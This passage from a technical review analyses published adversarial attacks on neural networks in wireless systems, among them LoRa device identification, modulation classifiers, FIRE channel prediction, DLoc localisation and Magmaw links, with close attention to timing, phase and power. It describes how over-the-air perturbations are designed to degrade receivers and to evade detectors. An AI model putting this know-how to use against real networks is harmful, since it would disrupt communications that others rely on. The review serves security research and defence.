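The simulated attacks targeted an autoencoder link, a modulation classifier and a network that estimates the channel and recovers the data in an OFDM receiver. Compared with a single universal perturbation, the generator did more damage to the autoencoder, slightly more to the OFDM receiver and no more to the modulation classifier. Its main advantage appeared when the receiver tried to subtract the perturbation. The generator still cut the modulation classifier's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23, while the single perturbation only reduced it to 0.67. Perturbations designed on a surrogate model were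 slightly less effective on all three tasks.

These results show that an attack can succeed with a random phase, but not how much the random phase weakens it, because Bahramali and colleagues did not run the same attack with the phase aligned. They also used one angle for the whole perturbation, which leaves out the steady rotation that a carrier frequency offset causes.

### Random start times in an OFDM system

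In one simulation, start times made almost no difference. In *Multiuser Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning for OFDM Detection*, Ye, Chen and Liu modelled the attacker as an interfering user of an OFDM system. A set of neural networks at the receiver reads frames of 128 symbols, half of them pilots, and outputs the transmitted bits. The victim and the attacker each start at a uniformly random position in the frame.

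The researchers tested random start times on the two attacks that had done best in their aligned tests. One, the virtual adversarial method, uses full knowledge of the networks to find a small change that shifts their output as much as possible. The other, ZOO, estimates gradients by sending trial inputs, which a radio attacker generally cannot do. Random start times barely changed the bit error rate under either attack.

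This is weak evidence that timing is unimportant, because other changes that should matter had little effect too. At a PSR of −50 dB, where the perturbation was about 3,000 times weaker than the receiver's noise, the virtual adversarial method still left 6 percent of bits wrong, which Ye and colleagues put at four times the rate without an attack. ZOO's error rate stayed between 4.2 and 5 percent over a wide range of powers. Applying OFDM modulation to the perturbation, which completely changes its shape in time, made little difference to the virtual adversarial method. A perturbation that works because of its shape should be sensitive to such changes, so something else in the simulation may have caused many of the errors.

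### Attacks on LoRa device identification

Ma and colleagues studied late timing together with an attacker who has access to neither the victim's model nor its devices. They recorded signals from two groups of ten LoRa devices. Group 1 had five LoPy4 and five Dragino boards, and Group 2 had ten LoPy4 boards. A software-defined radio received the signals in an office, two metres from the transmitter with a clear line of sight. The researchers describe these recordings as ideal.

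They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU) to identify the transmitting device, using 36,000 packets from each device. In tests on different days, all three classifiers identified the correct device for more than 92 percent of packets.

When the attacker knew the whole system and the exact packet, PGD at a PSR of −30 dB reduced the CNN's accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 percent. Making the classifier attribute packets to one chosen device took more power. The classifier attributed 21 percent of packets to that device at −30 dB and almost 99 percent at −5 dB. Ma and colleagues used universal perturbations for their more practical tests.

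#### Unknown models and devices

The researchers computed universal perturbations on six networks (two LSTMs, two GRUs and two CNNs) and tested each perturbation on all six. Perturbations transferred between the LSTM and GRU networks with success rates of 87 to 90 percent. Transfer to and from the CNNs varied more, with success rates as low as 49 percent. Even between the two CNNs, which differed by only two layers, perturbations computed on one fooled the other only 52 to 57 percent of the time.

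The perturbations also kept working over time, so an attacker would not have to recompute them often. One based on recordings from August and September 2022 fooled the CNN about 84 percent of the time at a PSR of −16 dB, and its success rate fluctuated around that level on recordings made up to early January 2023.

The attacker can also train on its own devices. Ma and colleagues computed perturbations from the attacker's devices (Group 1) and added them to packets from the victim's devices (Group 2). The victim's classifiers were trained only on Group 2. At a PSR of −25 dB, a perturbation from a different GRU network still caused errors on more than 75 percent of packets. However, half of the attacker's devices were the same model as all ten of the victim's.

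#### Four ways to time the perturbation

Ma and colleagues compared four ways of perturbing the eight repeated patterns of the LoRa preamble:

| Strategy | What the attacker adds to the preamble |
|---|---|
| Perfectly aligned | The complete perturbation, in the right place |
| Aligned after detection | Nothing during the first two patterns and a further delay of up to one millisecond, then the rest of the perturbation |
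| Continuous and unaligned | A perturbation repeated without regard to the packet's start |
| Plain noise | Random noise throughout |

The attack worked best with perfect alignment. Waiting to detect the packet before transmitting was second best, ahead of transmitting continuously without alignment. Plain noise, the baseline, had hardly any effect on the same classifiers at low power.

The ranking follows from how the signal reaches the classifier. The receiver always extracts the preamble starting from its first sample, so each part of a universal perturbation works best at a particular position. An attacker who waits loses the start of the perturbation, but the rest is correctly aligned. Continuous transmission covers the whole preamble but usually misaligns the perturbation. Plain noise mostly cancels out, as explained earlier. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since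 missing samples weakened their attack less than shifted ones did.

#### The combined test

In the final test, Ma and colleagues used three surrogate models to compute perturbations on one group of devices (Group 1), then added them, after the detection delay, to packets from different devices (Group 2) from three days in January 2023. At a PSR of −18 dB, about a sixtieth of the signal's power, a perturbation from a GRU surrogate made the CNN misidentify 81.7 percent of packets, 81.3 percentage points more than noise of the same power did. The paper's conclusion gives the success rate as 80.5 percent. Either figure describes only one of nine pairings of surrogate and target, but perturbations were more effective than noise against all three kinds of classifier.

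The attack's success rate in these tests levels off at 90 percent, however much power the attacker uses. A strong universal perturbation makes the classifier attribute every packet to the same device. With ten devices sending equally many packets, that answer is wrong for 90 percent of them. With five devices, the ceiling would be 80 percent. At a 90 percent success rate, the classifier no longer distinguishes the devices at all, and 81.7 percent is close to that point.

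Ma and colleagues transmitted no perturbations in their timing test, although they call it a real-time attack. The packets came from real devices, but a computer added each perturbation to the finished spectrogram, omitting part of the perturbation to imitate a late start. Over the air, the attacker's signal would combine with the packet's signal before the receiver computed the spectrogram. A spectrogram records signal strength at each time and frequency, and the strength of two combined signals depends on their relative phase. The test therefore leaves out the attacker's phase, frequency offset and channel. It also does not show that any radio wave could produce the required pattern in the spectrogram. The researchers say they chose this method to study the worst case.

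### The cost of misalignment in power

None of these studies directly measured how much extra power makes up for poor timing, but some of their results allow an estimate. The radar study gives success rates at several amplitude limits. If a perturbation uses the full limit, raising the limit fivefold raises the power 25-fold, or by 14 dB.

Guesmi and Alouani give success rates for two versions of an ordinary universal perturbation when aligned with the signal. The PGD version succeeded 57 percent of the time at an amplitude limit of 0.01 and 92 percent at 0.05. If the 36 percent loss from random shifts means percentage points, the shifted perturbation succeeded about 56 percent of the time at 0.05. It therefore needed five times the amplitude, or about 14 dB more power, to match the aligned one. The FGSM version was stronger at low amplitudes, which would make the difference larger.

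The shift-resistant perturbation reached about 86 percent, calculated the same way. The aligned PGD version would need a limit of about 0.044 to match it, which is only 1 dB less power. The gap with the FGSM version is about 9 dB.

When an attacker waits to detect a LoRa packet before transmitting, the perturbation covers 63 to 75 percent of the preamble. If every part of the preamble counts equally and the effect grows in proportion to the amplitude, the attacker has to raise the amplitude by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.6, or 2.5 to 4 dB, to compensate. This modest increase is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that, with more power, this attack performs almost as well as a perfectly aligned one.

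| Attack | Loss from misalignment at fixed power | Estimated extra power to restore the effect |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on a modulation classifier (Flowers and colleagues) | Accuracy rises by 20 percent after a four-sample shift | Unknown |
| PGD on radar echoes (Guesmi and Alouani) | Success falls from 87 to 1 percent | More than 14 dB |
| Universal, modulation classifier (Sadeghi and Larsson) | Small | Little or none |
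| Universal, radar echoes (Guesmi and Alouani) | Success falls by 36 percent | 14 dB or more |
| Universal and shift-resistant, radar echoes (Guesmi and Alouani) | Success about 6 points below an aligned universal perturbation | 1 to 9 dB |
| Universal, late but aligned, LoRa (Ma and colleagues) | Moderate | 2.5 to 4 dB |

These estimates cover only timing, and they compare each attack with its own aligned version, so they leave out the effect of not knowing the input. On the radar, PGD computed for each recording needed an amplitude limit of 0.002 to succeed 87 percent of the time. The universal perturbation designed for random delays and filtering succeeded 84 percent of the time at a limit of 0.05, which is 25 times as high and allows up to 28 dB more power.

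## A hardware attack by an unsynchronised transmitter

If a perturbation worked only when its phase and timing matched the victim's signal, an independent radio could do little more harm than a weak jammer. Liu et al. tested whether such matching is necessary with RAFA (RAdio Frequency Attack), in which the attacker shares no clock, trigger or timing information with the devices it attacks. They call it the first hardware implementation of an adversarial attack on a learned wireless system. Hou et al. and Sandler et al. had already transmitted perturbations in 2022, but with partial synchronisation.

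RAFA's attacker has one antenna. It does not know when the client (the phone or other device talking to the base station) transmits, where the client and the base station are, or what signal the base station receives. Its main advantage is that it knows the type of neural network and the steps that prepare the input, and has samples from the same distribution as the training data. It also knows the network's weights in most of the tests.

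### Two networks that read channel estimates

The first target, FIRE, predicts downlink channels. A base station with several antennas can serve several phones at once if it knows the downlink channel from each antenna to each phone. In networks with separate uplink and downlink bands, the phones have to measure the downlink channel and report it. Liu, Singh and colleagues estimate in *FIRE* that 64 antennas and eight phones in moving cars would need 54 megabits per second for these reports, on a 10 MHz band that can carry at most about 70. FIRE avoids the reports by using a variational autoencoder, which compresses the uplink channel to a few numbers and expands them into a prediction of the downlink channel.

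Liu and colleagues measure the quality of the prediction $\hat H$ against the true channel $H$ as a signal-to-noise ratio. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = -10\log_{10}\frac{\|\hat H - H\|^2}{\|H\|^2}$$

At 20 dB, the error has one hundredth of the channel's power.

DLoc, the other target, locates Wi-Fi devices indoors by combining channel estimates from several access points. Ayyalasomayajula, Arun and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Learning based Wireless Localization for Indoor Navigation* (2020). For each access point, DLoc computes the angle and travel time of the arriving signal and draws a heatmap of the floor, brightest where the device is most likely to be. A neural network then turns the heatmaps into one position.

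Both systems start from a channel estimate, the received preamble $Y$ divided by the known preamble $X$. If an attacker transmits $V$ over its own channel $G$ at the same time, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{Y}{X} = H + \frac{GV}{X} + \frac{W}{X}$$

where $W$ is noise. The attacker therefore only has to disturb the preamble, which RAFA covers by continuous repetition.

### Preparing the perturbation

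Because the attacker cannot know $H$, Liu and colleagues compute a universal perturbation, optimised over random phases and delays as described earlier. They start from random numbers, and for each batch of recorded channels they draw ten new combinations of phase, delay and noise and take up to ten gradient steps. They cap the perturbation on every subcarrier at a share of the client's average channel amplitude, 20 percent in the main test. Using the gradient itself worked better than using only its sign, as FGSM and PGD do.

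The method comes from image recognition. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted perturbations that survive rotation, scaling and changes of contrast, and they worked out how many random transformations a reliable test requires. With $n$ transformations, the measured share that a perturbation survives lies within $\psi$ of the true share, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$, if

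$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\eta}$$

An estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence requires 738 transformations. With ten, the estimate is accurate only to within 43 points. Liu and colleagues chose ten as a compromise between robustness and computing time. RAFA draws new transformations for every batch, so the finished perturbation has been exposed to many more than ten, but the attacker has no comparable guarantee that it will work at the next random offset.

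Both targets process the channel estimate before passing it to the neural network. Some of these steps, such as rounding up or picking the largest value, have no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues replaced them with smooth approximations that let the gradient reach the perturbation.

#### Learning the attacker's channel

The attacker also needs $G$, which it estimates by reciprocity. In the experiment, the base station was a Wi-Fi router that regularly broadcast beacons. The attacker's receiver estimated the channel from these beacons and passed the estimate to the program that computed the perturbation.

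The receiver and transmitter shared one antenna through a splitter. With separate antennas at 5 GHz, a 1.5-centimetre difference in the length of a direct path would shift the phase by 90 degrees.

Reciprocity applies to the air between the antennas, but each radio's electronics also change the signal's strength and phase. Liu and colleagues correct for the difference in transmit power but not for the phase, because the perturbation already has to work under a random phase and delay. Phase differences between the router's antennas could still distort the estimate. Base stations that rely on reciprocity can calibrate for these hardware differences, but an outsider has no access to the router's circuits.

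### The test with real radios

Liu and colleagues used a four-antenna Asus router as the base station in a 10-by-7-metre laboratory with metal cupboards, whiteboards and other obstacles. They trained their own version of FIRE on channels from the same room. The client was a software-defined radio that sent standard Wi-Fi packets from 16 positions in turn, while the router and the attacker stayed in place. At each position the attacker transmitted RAFA's perturbation, an ordinary universal perturbation and Gaussian noise for 10 seconds each, and repeated this five times. The router collected 8,000 channel estimates per position for each method.

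RAFA lowered the quality of FIRE's predictions by 4.06 dB on average, from 17.8 dB to about 13.7 dB. The prediction error grew from 1.7 to 4.2 percent of the channel's power. Gaussian noise caused a drop of 2.1 dB according to the paper's introduction, but 1.9 dB if RAFA's effect was 2.14 times that of noise, as the results section reports. The ordinary universal perturbation, which doesn't account for the radio path, caused a drop of about 1.8 dB, no more than noise did.

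A loss of 4 dB is enough to matter because serving several phones at once takes a channel quality of 15 to 20 dB, according to Liu, Singh and colleagues. FIRE stayed within that range under noise but fell below it under RAFA. Liu and colleagues calculate that RAFA cut the data rate per unit of bandwidth by 27 percent, while noise cut it by 13 percent. They derived these figures from the channel quality rather than by sending data to several clients.

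The perturbation had 4.7 percent of the client's power at the base station, a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −13.3 dB. The average drop grew with power, from 2.14 dB with the cap at 15 percent to 7.4 dB at 25 percent. All three methods had the same amplitude cap, but not necessarily the same average power. Gaussian noise has occasional high peaks, so noise that stays under a cap usually has less average power than a perturbation that stays close to it. Some of RAFA's lead over noise may therefore come from higher power.

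It is also unclear how far the attack exploits a weakness of neural networks. Interference with 4.7 percent of the client's power limits any plain channel estimate to 13.3 dB. A base station that uses one frequency for both directions takes its uplink estimate as the downlink channel, and that estimate would degrade about as much as FIRE's did, even though no neural network is involved. With the cap at 30 percent, the perturbation had 8.6 percent of the client's power, which limits a plain estimate to 10.7 dB, and FIRE fell to about 10 dB. At these powers, FIRE seems to pass the disturbance on at roughly its original size instead of magnifying it.

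Liu and colleagues distinguish RAFA from jamming and call it surreptitious because its power is low. But an attacker who transmits continuously also disturbs the data that follow the preamble. At −13.3 dB, the signal-to-interference ratio of the data on a single antenna is at most 13.3 dB, which is too low for the densest Wi-Fi modulations. A receiver with several antennas can suppress part of this interference. The experiment measured channel predictions but not packet errors, so it does not show whether users would first notice the damage to FIRE or ordinary interference.

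### Location errors in a simulation

The attack on DLoc was a trace-driven simulation. DLoc needs training data from a robot that records its exact position along with the channels. Liu and colleagues did not have that robot, so they used the published recordings from four access points with four antennas each. They picked other channels from the same recordings as the attacker's channels, passed the perturbation through them, and added random time and frequency offsets.

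Without an attack, the median location error was 1.04 metres. RAFA increased it by 0.71 metres, and in 30 percent of cases it added more than a metre. The ordinary universal perturbation and Gaussian noise had little effect. In the results section, the perturbation added 2 centimetres and the noise added 8 centimetres. The introduction gives 2 centimetres for Gaussian noise, which is probably a mix-up of the two.

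Liu and colleagues raised the power cap to 50 percent for this attack, and the perturbation had 51.8 percent of the client's power, a ratio of −2.9 dB. They say the power was high because a single transmitting antenna has to disturb all 16 receiving antennas with the same waveform.

The simulated attacker also knew its channel to every access point exactly, whereas the laboratory attacker had to estimate it from beacons. The DLoc result shows that a suitable perturbation exists even with random offsets, but not whether an attacker could learn 16 channels well enough to produce it.

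### What each part of the design contributes

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of RAFA's design. In one version, they computed the perturbation without the attacker's channel. In another, they computed it without random phases and delays. They give the losses as percentages, and the table applies these to the main results:

| Perturbation | Drop in FIRE's channel quality | Increase in DLoc's median error |
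|---|---|---|
| Complete RAFA | 4.06 dB | 0.71 m |
| Designed without random phases and delays | About 3.8 dB (7.5 percent less) | About 0.19 m (73.4 percent less) |
| Designed without the attacker's channel | About 1.6 dB (59.5 percent less) | More than 0.19 m |
| Ordinary universal perturbation | About 1.8 dB | 0.02 m |
| Gaussian noise | About 1.9 dB | 0.08 m |

Against FIRE, practically all of RAFA's advantage over noise came from knowing the channel. Preparing for random offsets hardly mattered.

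One reason may be that FIRE compresses its input. According to Xu and colleagues, who reused the network, it reduces each uplink channel to 50 numbers. Such a network learns which patterns across antennas and subcarriers are typical of real channels, and it can discard much of what does not fit. The attacker's channel multiplies the perturbation by a different complex number on every antenna and subcarrier. Without a correction, this scrambles the pattern, and what arrives probably resembles noise. A random phase only rotates the whole perturbation by the same angle, which leaves its pattern intact.

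FIRE's standardisation of phase and delay, which Liu and colleagues suggest as the reason, can be only part of the explanation. FIRE divides the channel at every antenna by the channel at the first antenna and removes the steady change of phase across the subcarriers that a delay causes, but neither step removes the angle between the perturbation and the client's signal. Suppose two antennas both have a true channel of 1, and a perturbation of size 0.2 reaches only the second. After the division, the second antenna's value is $1 + 0.2e^{j\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ is that angle, which is random. The value is 1.2 when $\varphi$ is 0 degrees and 0.8 when it is 180 degrees.

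For FIRE, however, both values are equally wrong. A classifier makes a mistake only if the perturbation pushes the input across a boundary, so the direction of the push is decisive. FIRE predicts a quantity, and a deviation in any direction is an error. Let $d$ be the error that FIRE makes without an attack and $r$ the change that the perturbation causes in the prediction. If turning the perturbation turns $r$ by the same angle, which is only approximately true, the squared error becomes

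$$\|d + e^{j\varphi}r\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(e^{j\varphi}\,d^{*}r\big) + \|r\|^2$$

The middle term averages to zero over random phases. The last term, which is the curvature effect discussed earlier, does not depend on the phase and causes most of the damage at RAFA's power. The average error rose by about 2.6 percent of the channel's power, against 1.7 percent without an attack.

DLoc reacts differently because a delay changes its heatmaps, and its network searches for a position on which they agree. A delay of 50 nanoseconds moves a signal 15 metres along the distance axis, which is comparable to the size of the test area. A perturbation designed for one delay may put a false peak in a plausible place, but a random delay can move that peak off the map. One designed for many delays can avoid depending on a single peak.

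Liu and colleagues' explanation, that the misalignment differs at each access point, holds only partly for real radios. An access point's clock shifts the client's and attacker's signals equally, so the attacker's start time and phase relative to the client are the same at every access point, apart from differences in travel time. If the simulation drew separate offsets for each access point, it made the attack harder than it would be for a real transmitter.

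The main obstacle to an attack depends on the target's input and on what counts as an error, so these results contradict the claim that synchronisation is the key obstacle for every attack. An unsynchronised radio did about twice as much damage to FIRE as noise did, and knowing the channel mattered far more than preparing for random offsets. Against DLoc, preparing for the offsets mattered most, but the attacker could do that in software alone.

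The 7.5 percent shows only how much it helps to prepare for random offsets, because the perturbation arrived with them in both versions of the attack. Liu and colleagues did not test a synchronised attacker, who might have done far more damage, so the figure does not show how much the attack loses by being unsynchronised. They also did not attack a classifier, for which the direction of the perturbation should matter more.

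### How far the result carries beyond the laboratory

Liu and colleagues reimplemented both targets from the published descriptions, with help from the original designers. Their FIRE has seven layers in each half, three or four more than the original, and its accuracy was similar to the published figure. Their DLoc may be less accurate than the original. Its median error was 1.04 metres, while Ayyalasomayajula and colleagues reported about 0.65 metres in the larger of their two test areas. They reported 1.05 metres only when they tested the network on an unseen furniture layout with an extra reflector.

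The FIRE experiment used one room, one attacker position and one router, which had four antennas. FIRE's designers evaluated it mainly on recordings from base stations with 96 antennas. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a base station with more antennas should be harder to attack from a single antenna.

The attacker's training data were also better than an eavesdropper could easily collect. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can gather samples by overhearing the client, but it would then record the channel from the client to itself. In the experiments, the samples came from the same distribution as the target's training data. Even the black-box test, in which the attacker computed the perturbation on a surrogate with four fewer layers, used data from the same laboratory. In a trace-driven simulation, that perturbation lowered FIRE's quality by 5.7 dB at a cap of 25 percent, only 0.5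 dB less than with full knowledge of the network. The test shows that the attacker does not need the network's weights, but it does not establish whether the attacker needs data from the site.

Later work by an overlapping team leaves it unclear how strong the attack is. Xu and colleagues applied RAFA to FIRE again and found that quality fell by about 3.5 dB at a cap of 20 percent, close to the original result. But they also list a quality of 5.35 dB at 15 percent, far worse than at the higher caps, and their value for 25 percent is the same as Liu and colleagues' value for 30 percent.

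The attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the client's signal. Liu and colleagues simulated a hypothetical attacker who knows each exact input and computes a new perturbation for it, while still allowing for random offsets. At a cap of 30 percent, this attacker lowered FIRE's quality by 10.97 dB, compared with 7.77 dB for RAFA, and so caused about twice as much error power. Xu and colleagues likewise call the universal perturbation a weaker form of attack. Retraining FIRE on perturbations recovered about half of the quality lost to RAFA at the same cap.

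A harder problem is that FIRE is meant for mobile networks with separate uplink and downlink frequencies, where neither the attacker nor the base station can rely on reciprocity. The attacker could try to infer the uplink channel from the downlink channel, as Vasisht, Kumar and colleagues (2016) did in *Eliminating Channel Feedback in Next-Generation Cellular Networks*. Liu, Singh and colleagues found that earlier methods of this kind reached a quality of 5 to 8 dB, or an error with about 16 to 32 percent of the channel's power. Such an estimate might preserve part of the perturbation's effect, but the experiment did not test this.

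The attacker also has to finish computing the perturbation before its channel to the base station changes. On an inexpensive graphics card, one perturbation for FIRE took 13 seconds on average, according to the description of the hardware, or about 30 seconds with the settings of the main test. A channel at 2 GHz typically stays nearly constant for only 50 milliseconds for a pedestrian and 2.5 milliseconds for a moving car, according to Liu, Singh and colleagues. The client can move, because RAFA does not depend on the client's channel, but the attacker, the base station and the people and objects that reflect the signal between them must stay still. An attacker with a fixed antenna in a quiet room may have enough time, but if the attacker carried the transmitter, the channel would change before the first perturbation was ready.

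## Other experiments in which perturbations were transmitted

RAFA attacks the preamble, but several other teams have transmitted perturbations against models that process the data part of a signal, which an outside attacker cannot know in advance.

### A modulation classifier and a second radio

Sandler and colleagues wanted to hide a group of transmitters, such as a swarm of drones, from an eavesdropper who uses a neural network to identify their modulation. One drone with a software-defined radio would transmit a perturbation for the whole group. Flowers and colleagues call this arrangement "cover".

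PGD is too slow for a radio that delivers 10 million samples per second, so Sandler and colleagues computed their perturbations in advance. They made one universal perturbation for all signals and one for each modulation. During a transmission, the radio only has to load a perturbation and send it. Choosing a modulation-specific one requires knowing which modulation the transmitters are using, which an ally knows but a hostile attacker might not.

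The target classifier used 1,024 samples to distinguish 24 modulations and was right 82.5 percent of the time at signal-to-noise ratios above 10 dB. When the team added the perturbations by computer, the ones made for each modulation did more damage than the universal one and, at low power, more than PGD. PGD must have missed the best perturbations, because an attacker who can choose a new perturbation for each input could always choose the one made for its modulation.

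In the first radio test, one radio transmitted signals with the perturbation already added, and another received them at distances of 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres), at a carrier frequency of 5 GHz. At 4 feet, the classifier's accuracy was 5.4 percent lower than in simulation for clean signals and 3.7 percent lower for perturbed ones. Accuracy changed by less than 1 percent between 4 and 16 feet, although the signal weakened by 11.8 dB. The perturbation left the same antenna and weakened by the same amount, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio stayed constant. If an attacker with a separate transmitter moved four times as far away, the perturbation would weaken by about 12 dB relative to the victim's signal.

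As controls, the researchers also transmitted Gaussian noise and a copy of the perturbation with its samples in random order, both at the same strength as the perturbation. Neither lowered accuracy much, so the perturbation's effect came from its shape rather than its power. In a decoding test with the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, the bit error rate was less than 1 percent higher than with equally strong noise, so an intended receiver could still read the message.

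All these recordings had little noise. In a simulation that added noise after the perturbation, both kinds of precomputed perturbation had no more effect than noise alone once the noise was strong enough. PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

#### Sending the perturbation separately

In the most relevant test, one radio transmitted only the perturbation. The other radio transmitted the victim's signals and received the mixture through a second antenna, because the team had only two radios. The two radios started at random times relative to each other. The attack lost only a moderate part of its effect compared with sending the signals and the perturbation from one device. Sandler and colleagues plot the accuracies for this test but do not give the exact figures.

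Two conditions made the test easier than a real attack. One was the clock cable mentioned earlier, which removed the carrier frequency offset. If the radios took 10 million samples per second, an input of 1,024 samples would last 102 microseconds. An offset of 3 parts per million, or 15 kHz at 5 GHz, would rotate the perturbation's phase 1.5 times in that period. By the formula given earlier, at most 21 percent of the first-order effect would remain, and restoring the full effect would take about 24 times the power.

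The radios also had a clear line of sight, and the standard distance was only 4 feet. Over such a short path, the channel probably scales and phase-shifts every part of the perturbation by nearly the same amount, and the perturbation already allowed for a random phase shift. This may explain why the attack worked without a channel estimate.

### Links that send images, video, speech and text

*Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) attacked links that have a neural network at each end. The transmitter's network converts an image, a video, speech or a sentence directly into radio symbols, and the receiver's network recovers the content. This is called joint source-channel coding because one network performs both compression and error correction. The transmitter moves each symbol to the nearest point in a QPSK, 16-QAM or 64-QAM constellation and sends the symbols by OFDM.

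The attacker knows that the link uses OFDM and an autoencoder, and it knows the possible modulations and coding rates. It does not know the networks' structure or weights, and it cannot observe their output. It also does not know what kind of content the victim is sending, which modulation or coding rate the victim uses, how the symbols are distributed over the subcarriers, or the channel between the victim's transmitter and receiver.

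To cope with this, Chang and colleagues trained a generator network, like that of Bahramali and colleagues, against surrogate links for all four kinds of content, with three modulations and two coding rates. Before adding a perturbation $\delta$ to a surrogate signal, they transformed its value on subcarrier $k$ of OFDM symbol $i$ as follows:

$$P(\delta)_{i,k} = M\big(\Gamma(K(\delta))\big)_{i,k}\; e^{j\varphi}\, e^{-j2\pi f_k \Delta t}$$

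$K$ repeats the perturbation until it covers the longest possible message. $\Gamma$ shuffles its values among the subcarriers, and $M$ scales it down to the permitted power. The last two factors are the random phase and delay introduced earlier. The generator learns to do as much damage as possible over many random choices of these settings. As in the attack by Jiang and colleagues, it is also trained against a second network that learns to detect attacked signals.

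The attacker's own channel also varies during training. Chang and colleagues moved the attacker's antenna around and measured 2,000 channels to the receiver. The generator is trained on what such channels usually look like, without information about which one will apply during the attack, so the attacker does not have to recompute anything when the channel changes. An outsider would have to collect similar measurements by listening to the receiver's beacons from many positions.

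#### The radio test

The victim's transmitter and receiver were two software-defined radios communicating at 2.4 GHz in a 10-by-8-metre indoor space. The attacker used a third radio with one antenna, placed behind a wall. Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker is not synchronised, and they describe no cable or common clock between the radios. However, their training applies a single random phase to the whole perturbation, so it does not model the steady phase rotation that a frequency offset causes.

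The attacker transmits continuously. On a Wi-Fi network, devices listen before they send and wait if the channel is busy. If the perturbation were strong enough at the victim's transmitter, the victim would stop sending, and the attack would amount to ordinary jamming.

At perturbation-to-signal ratios of −20 to −10 dB, the attack lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio of received images by up to 8.04 dB, which corresponds to about a 6.4-fold increase in the mean squared error of the pixels. Video lost slightly more, 8.29 dB, because the receiver uses earlier frames to build later ones, which carries errors forward. For speech, the mean squared error was up to 3.91 times as large as under the attacks used for comparison. The BLEU score for text fell to 0.338, where 1 is a perfect match with the original. In one example, "Due to their geographical location" arrived as "Due also their learning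 minister".

The damage also affected programs that use the received content. Classifiers that identify human activities in video, or events from images and sound together, were wrong in 81.6 percent of cases on average. An attacker with full knowledge of these classifiers did 8.7 percent better. Blocking the direct path between the victim's transmitter and receiver made little difference to the attack. When the images were encrypted, the attack still reduced their quality by up to 5.88 dB.

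Most of the advantage over simpler attacks came from training on many kinds of signal. The attack lowered image quality by up to 5.68 dB more than an ordinary universal perturbation and up to 4.85 dB more than one prepared only for random timing and phase. If both figures refer to the same power, preparing for timing and phase contributed about 0.8 dB. A generator trained on simple coded messages, following the method of Bahramali and colleagues, did about as much damage as Gaussian noise.

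#### Why it does more damage than noise

Chang and colleagues plot the effect of Gaussian noise without giving values, but their attack clearly did more damage than noise of the same power. This does not by itself show that the attack exploits a weakness of neural networks. Training shuffles the perturbation's values, so the generator cannot rely on placing a certain value on a certain subcarrier, but it can still control how unevenly the power is distributed, which may explain the extra damage.

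If the victim sends QPSK and the perturbation-to-signal ratio is −10 dB, Gaussian noise with the same power as the perturbation moves about 0.16 percent of symbols across a decision boundary. If the attacker instead puts all the power on a tenth of the symbols, the perturbation there is as strong as the signal. With random phases, half of those symbols cross a boundary, so 5 percent of all symbols are wrong. A conventional receiver would make the same symbol errors, although its error-correcting code might repair them.

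However, perturbations trained on a single kind of content did less damage to the other kinds, which suggests that the generator does learn something about particular networks. Chang and colleagues did not test a conventional link under the same attack, or noise with the same uneven power, either of which would help to separate the two explanations.

They also attacked FIRE and DLoc, the two systems that RAFA had targeted, at a ratio of −12 dB. Their attack lowered FIRE's quality by 3.8 dB more than RAFA did and caused 1.73 times as much location error in DLoc on average. But they had first retrained both systems with the defence that RAFA's designers proposed against RAFA, so the comparison favours the newer attack.

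#### Tests against defences

Chang and colleagues tested defenders with different amounts of knowledge. Most knew the generator's structure, its training method and the typical channels, but not its weights. Such a defender can train its own generator and use it in three ways.

Adversarial training (retraining the victim's networks on perturbed signals) did not protect the links, and it lowered their quality when there was no attack. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the huge number of perturbations the generator can produce, and partly to the difference between the defender's generator and the attacker's.

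Subtracting an estimated perturbation from the received signal lowered the accuracy of the video and event classifiers by a further 3.6 percent on average. If the estimate is as strong as the real perturbation but unrelated to it, subtracting it doubles the power of the disturbance.

A detector trained to recognise perturbed signals did little better than guessing. Given one clean and one attacked signal, it would score the attacked one higher 54 to 57 percent of the time, even after further training on attacked signals. It caught about 75 percent of attacks when the generator was trained without the second network, which penalises detectable signals. Training against detection therefore made the attacks much harder to detect. A defender could also train a new detector against the finished generator, but the test covers this only partly because the defender did not have the attacker's weights.

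The last two defenders knew everything about the attack, including the exact perturbation, except that one of them did not know its timing and phase. That defender reduced the attack's effect by no more than about 21 percent, while the other removed the attack completely. Misalignment therefore hampers a defender trying to cancel a perturbation much as it hampers the attacker.

### Gradient attacks with a third radio

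Shtaiwi, Hussein and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of Real-Time Adversarial Attacks on DNN-based Modulation Classifier*, attacked a live classifier in a set-up with three radios. Sultana's master's thesis from the same year, *Practical implementation of modulation classification and adversarial attacks*, was supervised by one of the paper's co-authors and describes closely related work. It adds an attacker to a transmitter and a receiver built from software-defined radios. The attacker uses FGSM against three neural networks that distinguish BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM.

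In a laboratory, experimenters can give the attacker the exact input that FGSM needs by having the transmitter repeat a stored signal or by sending the attacker the signal by cable. They can also align the radios with a common clock. With such help, the experiment would show that a perturbation survives transmission, but not that an outsider could produce it. The thesis abstract doesn't say where the attacker's input came from or whether the radios shared a clock, and it calls the loss of accuracy significant without giving figures. The result therefore adds little to the evidence on synchronisation.

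### Perturbations added by the legitimate transmitter

In a self-protect attack, alignment comes free, so hardware tests of this kind mainly show what noise and imperfect radios do to a perturbation.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Interception Waveform*, searched for the weakest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Each round of their method moves the perturbation along the gradient, then makes it 5 percent smaller if the classifier is already wrong and 5 percent larger otherwise. After 100 rounds, a perturbation with about a hundredth of the signal's power reduced the accuracy of a 24-modulation classifier from about 94 percent to almost zero, with no channel noise.

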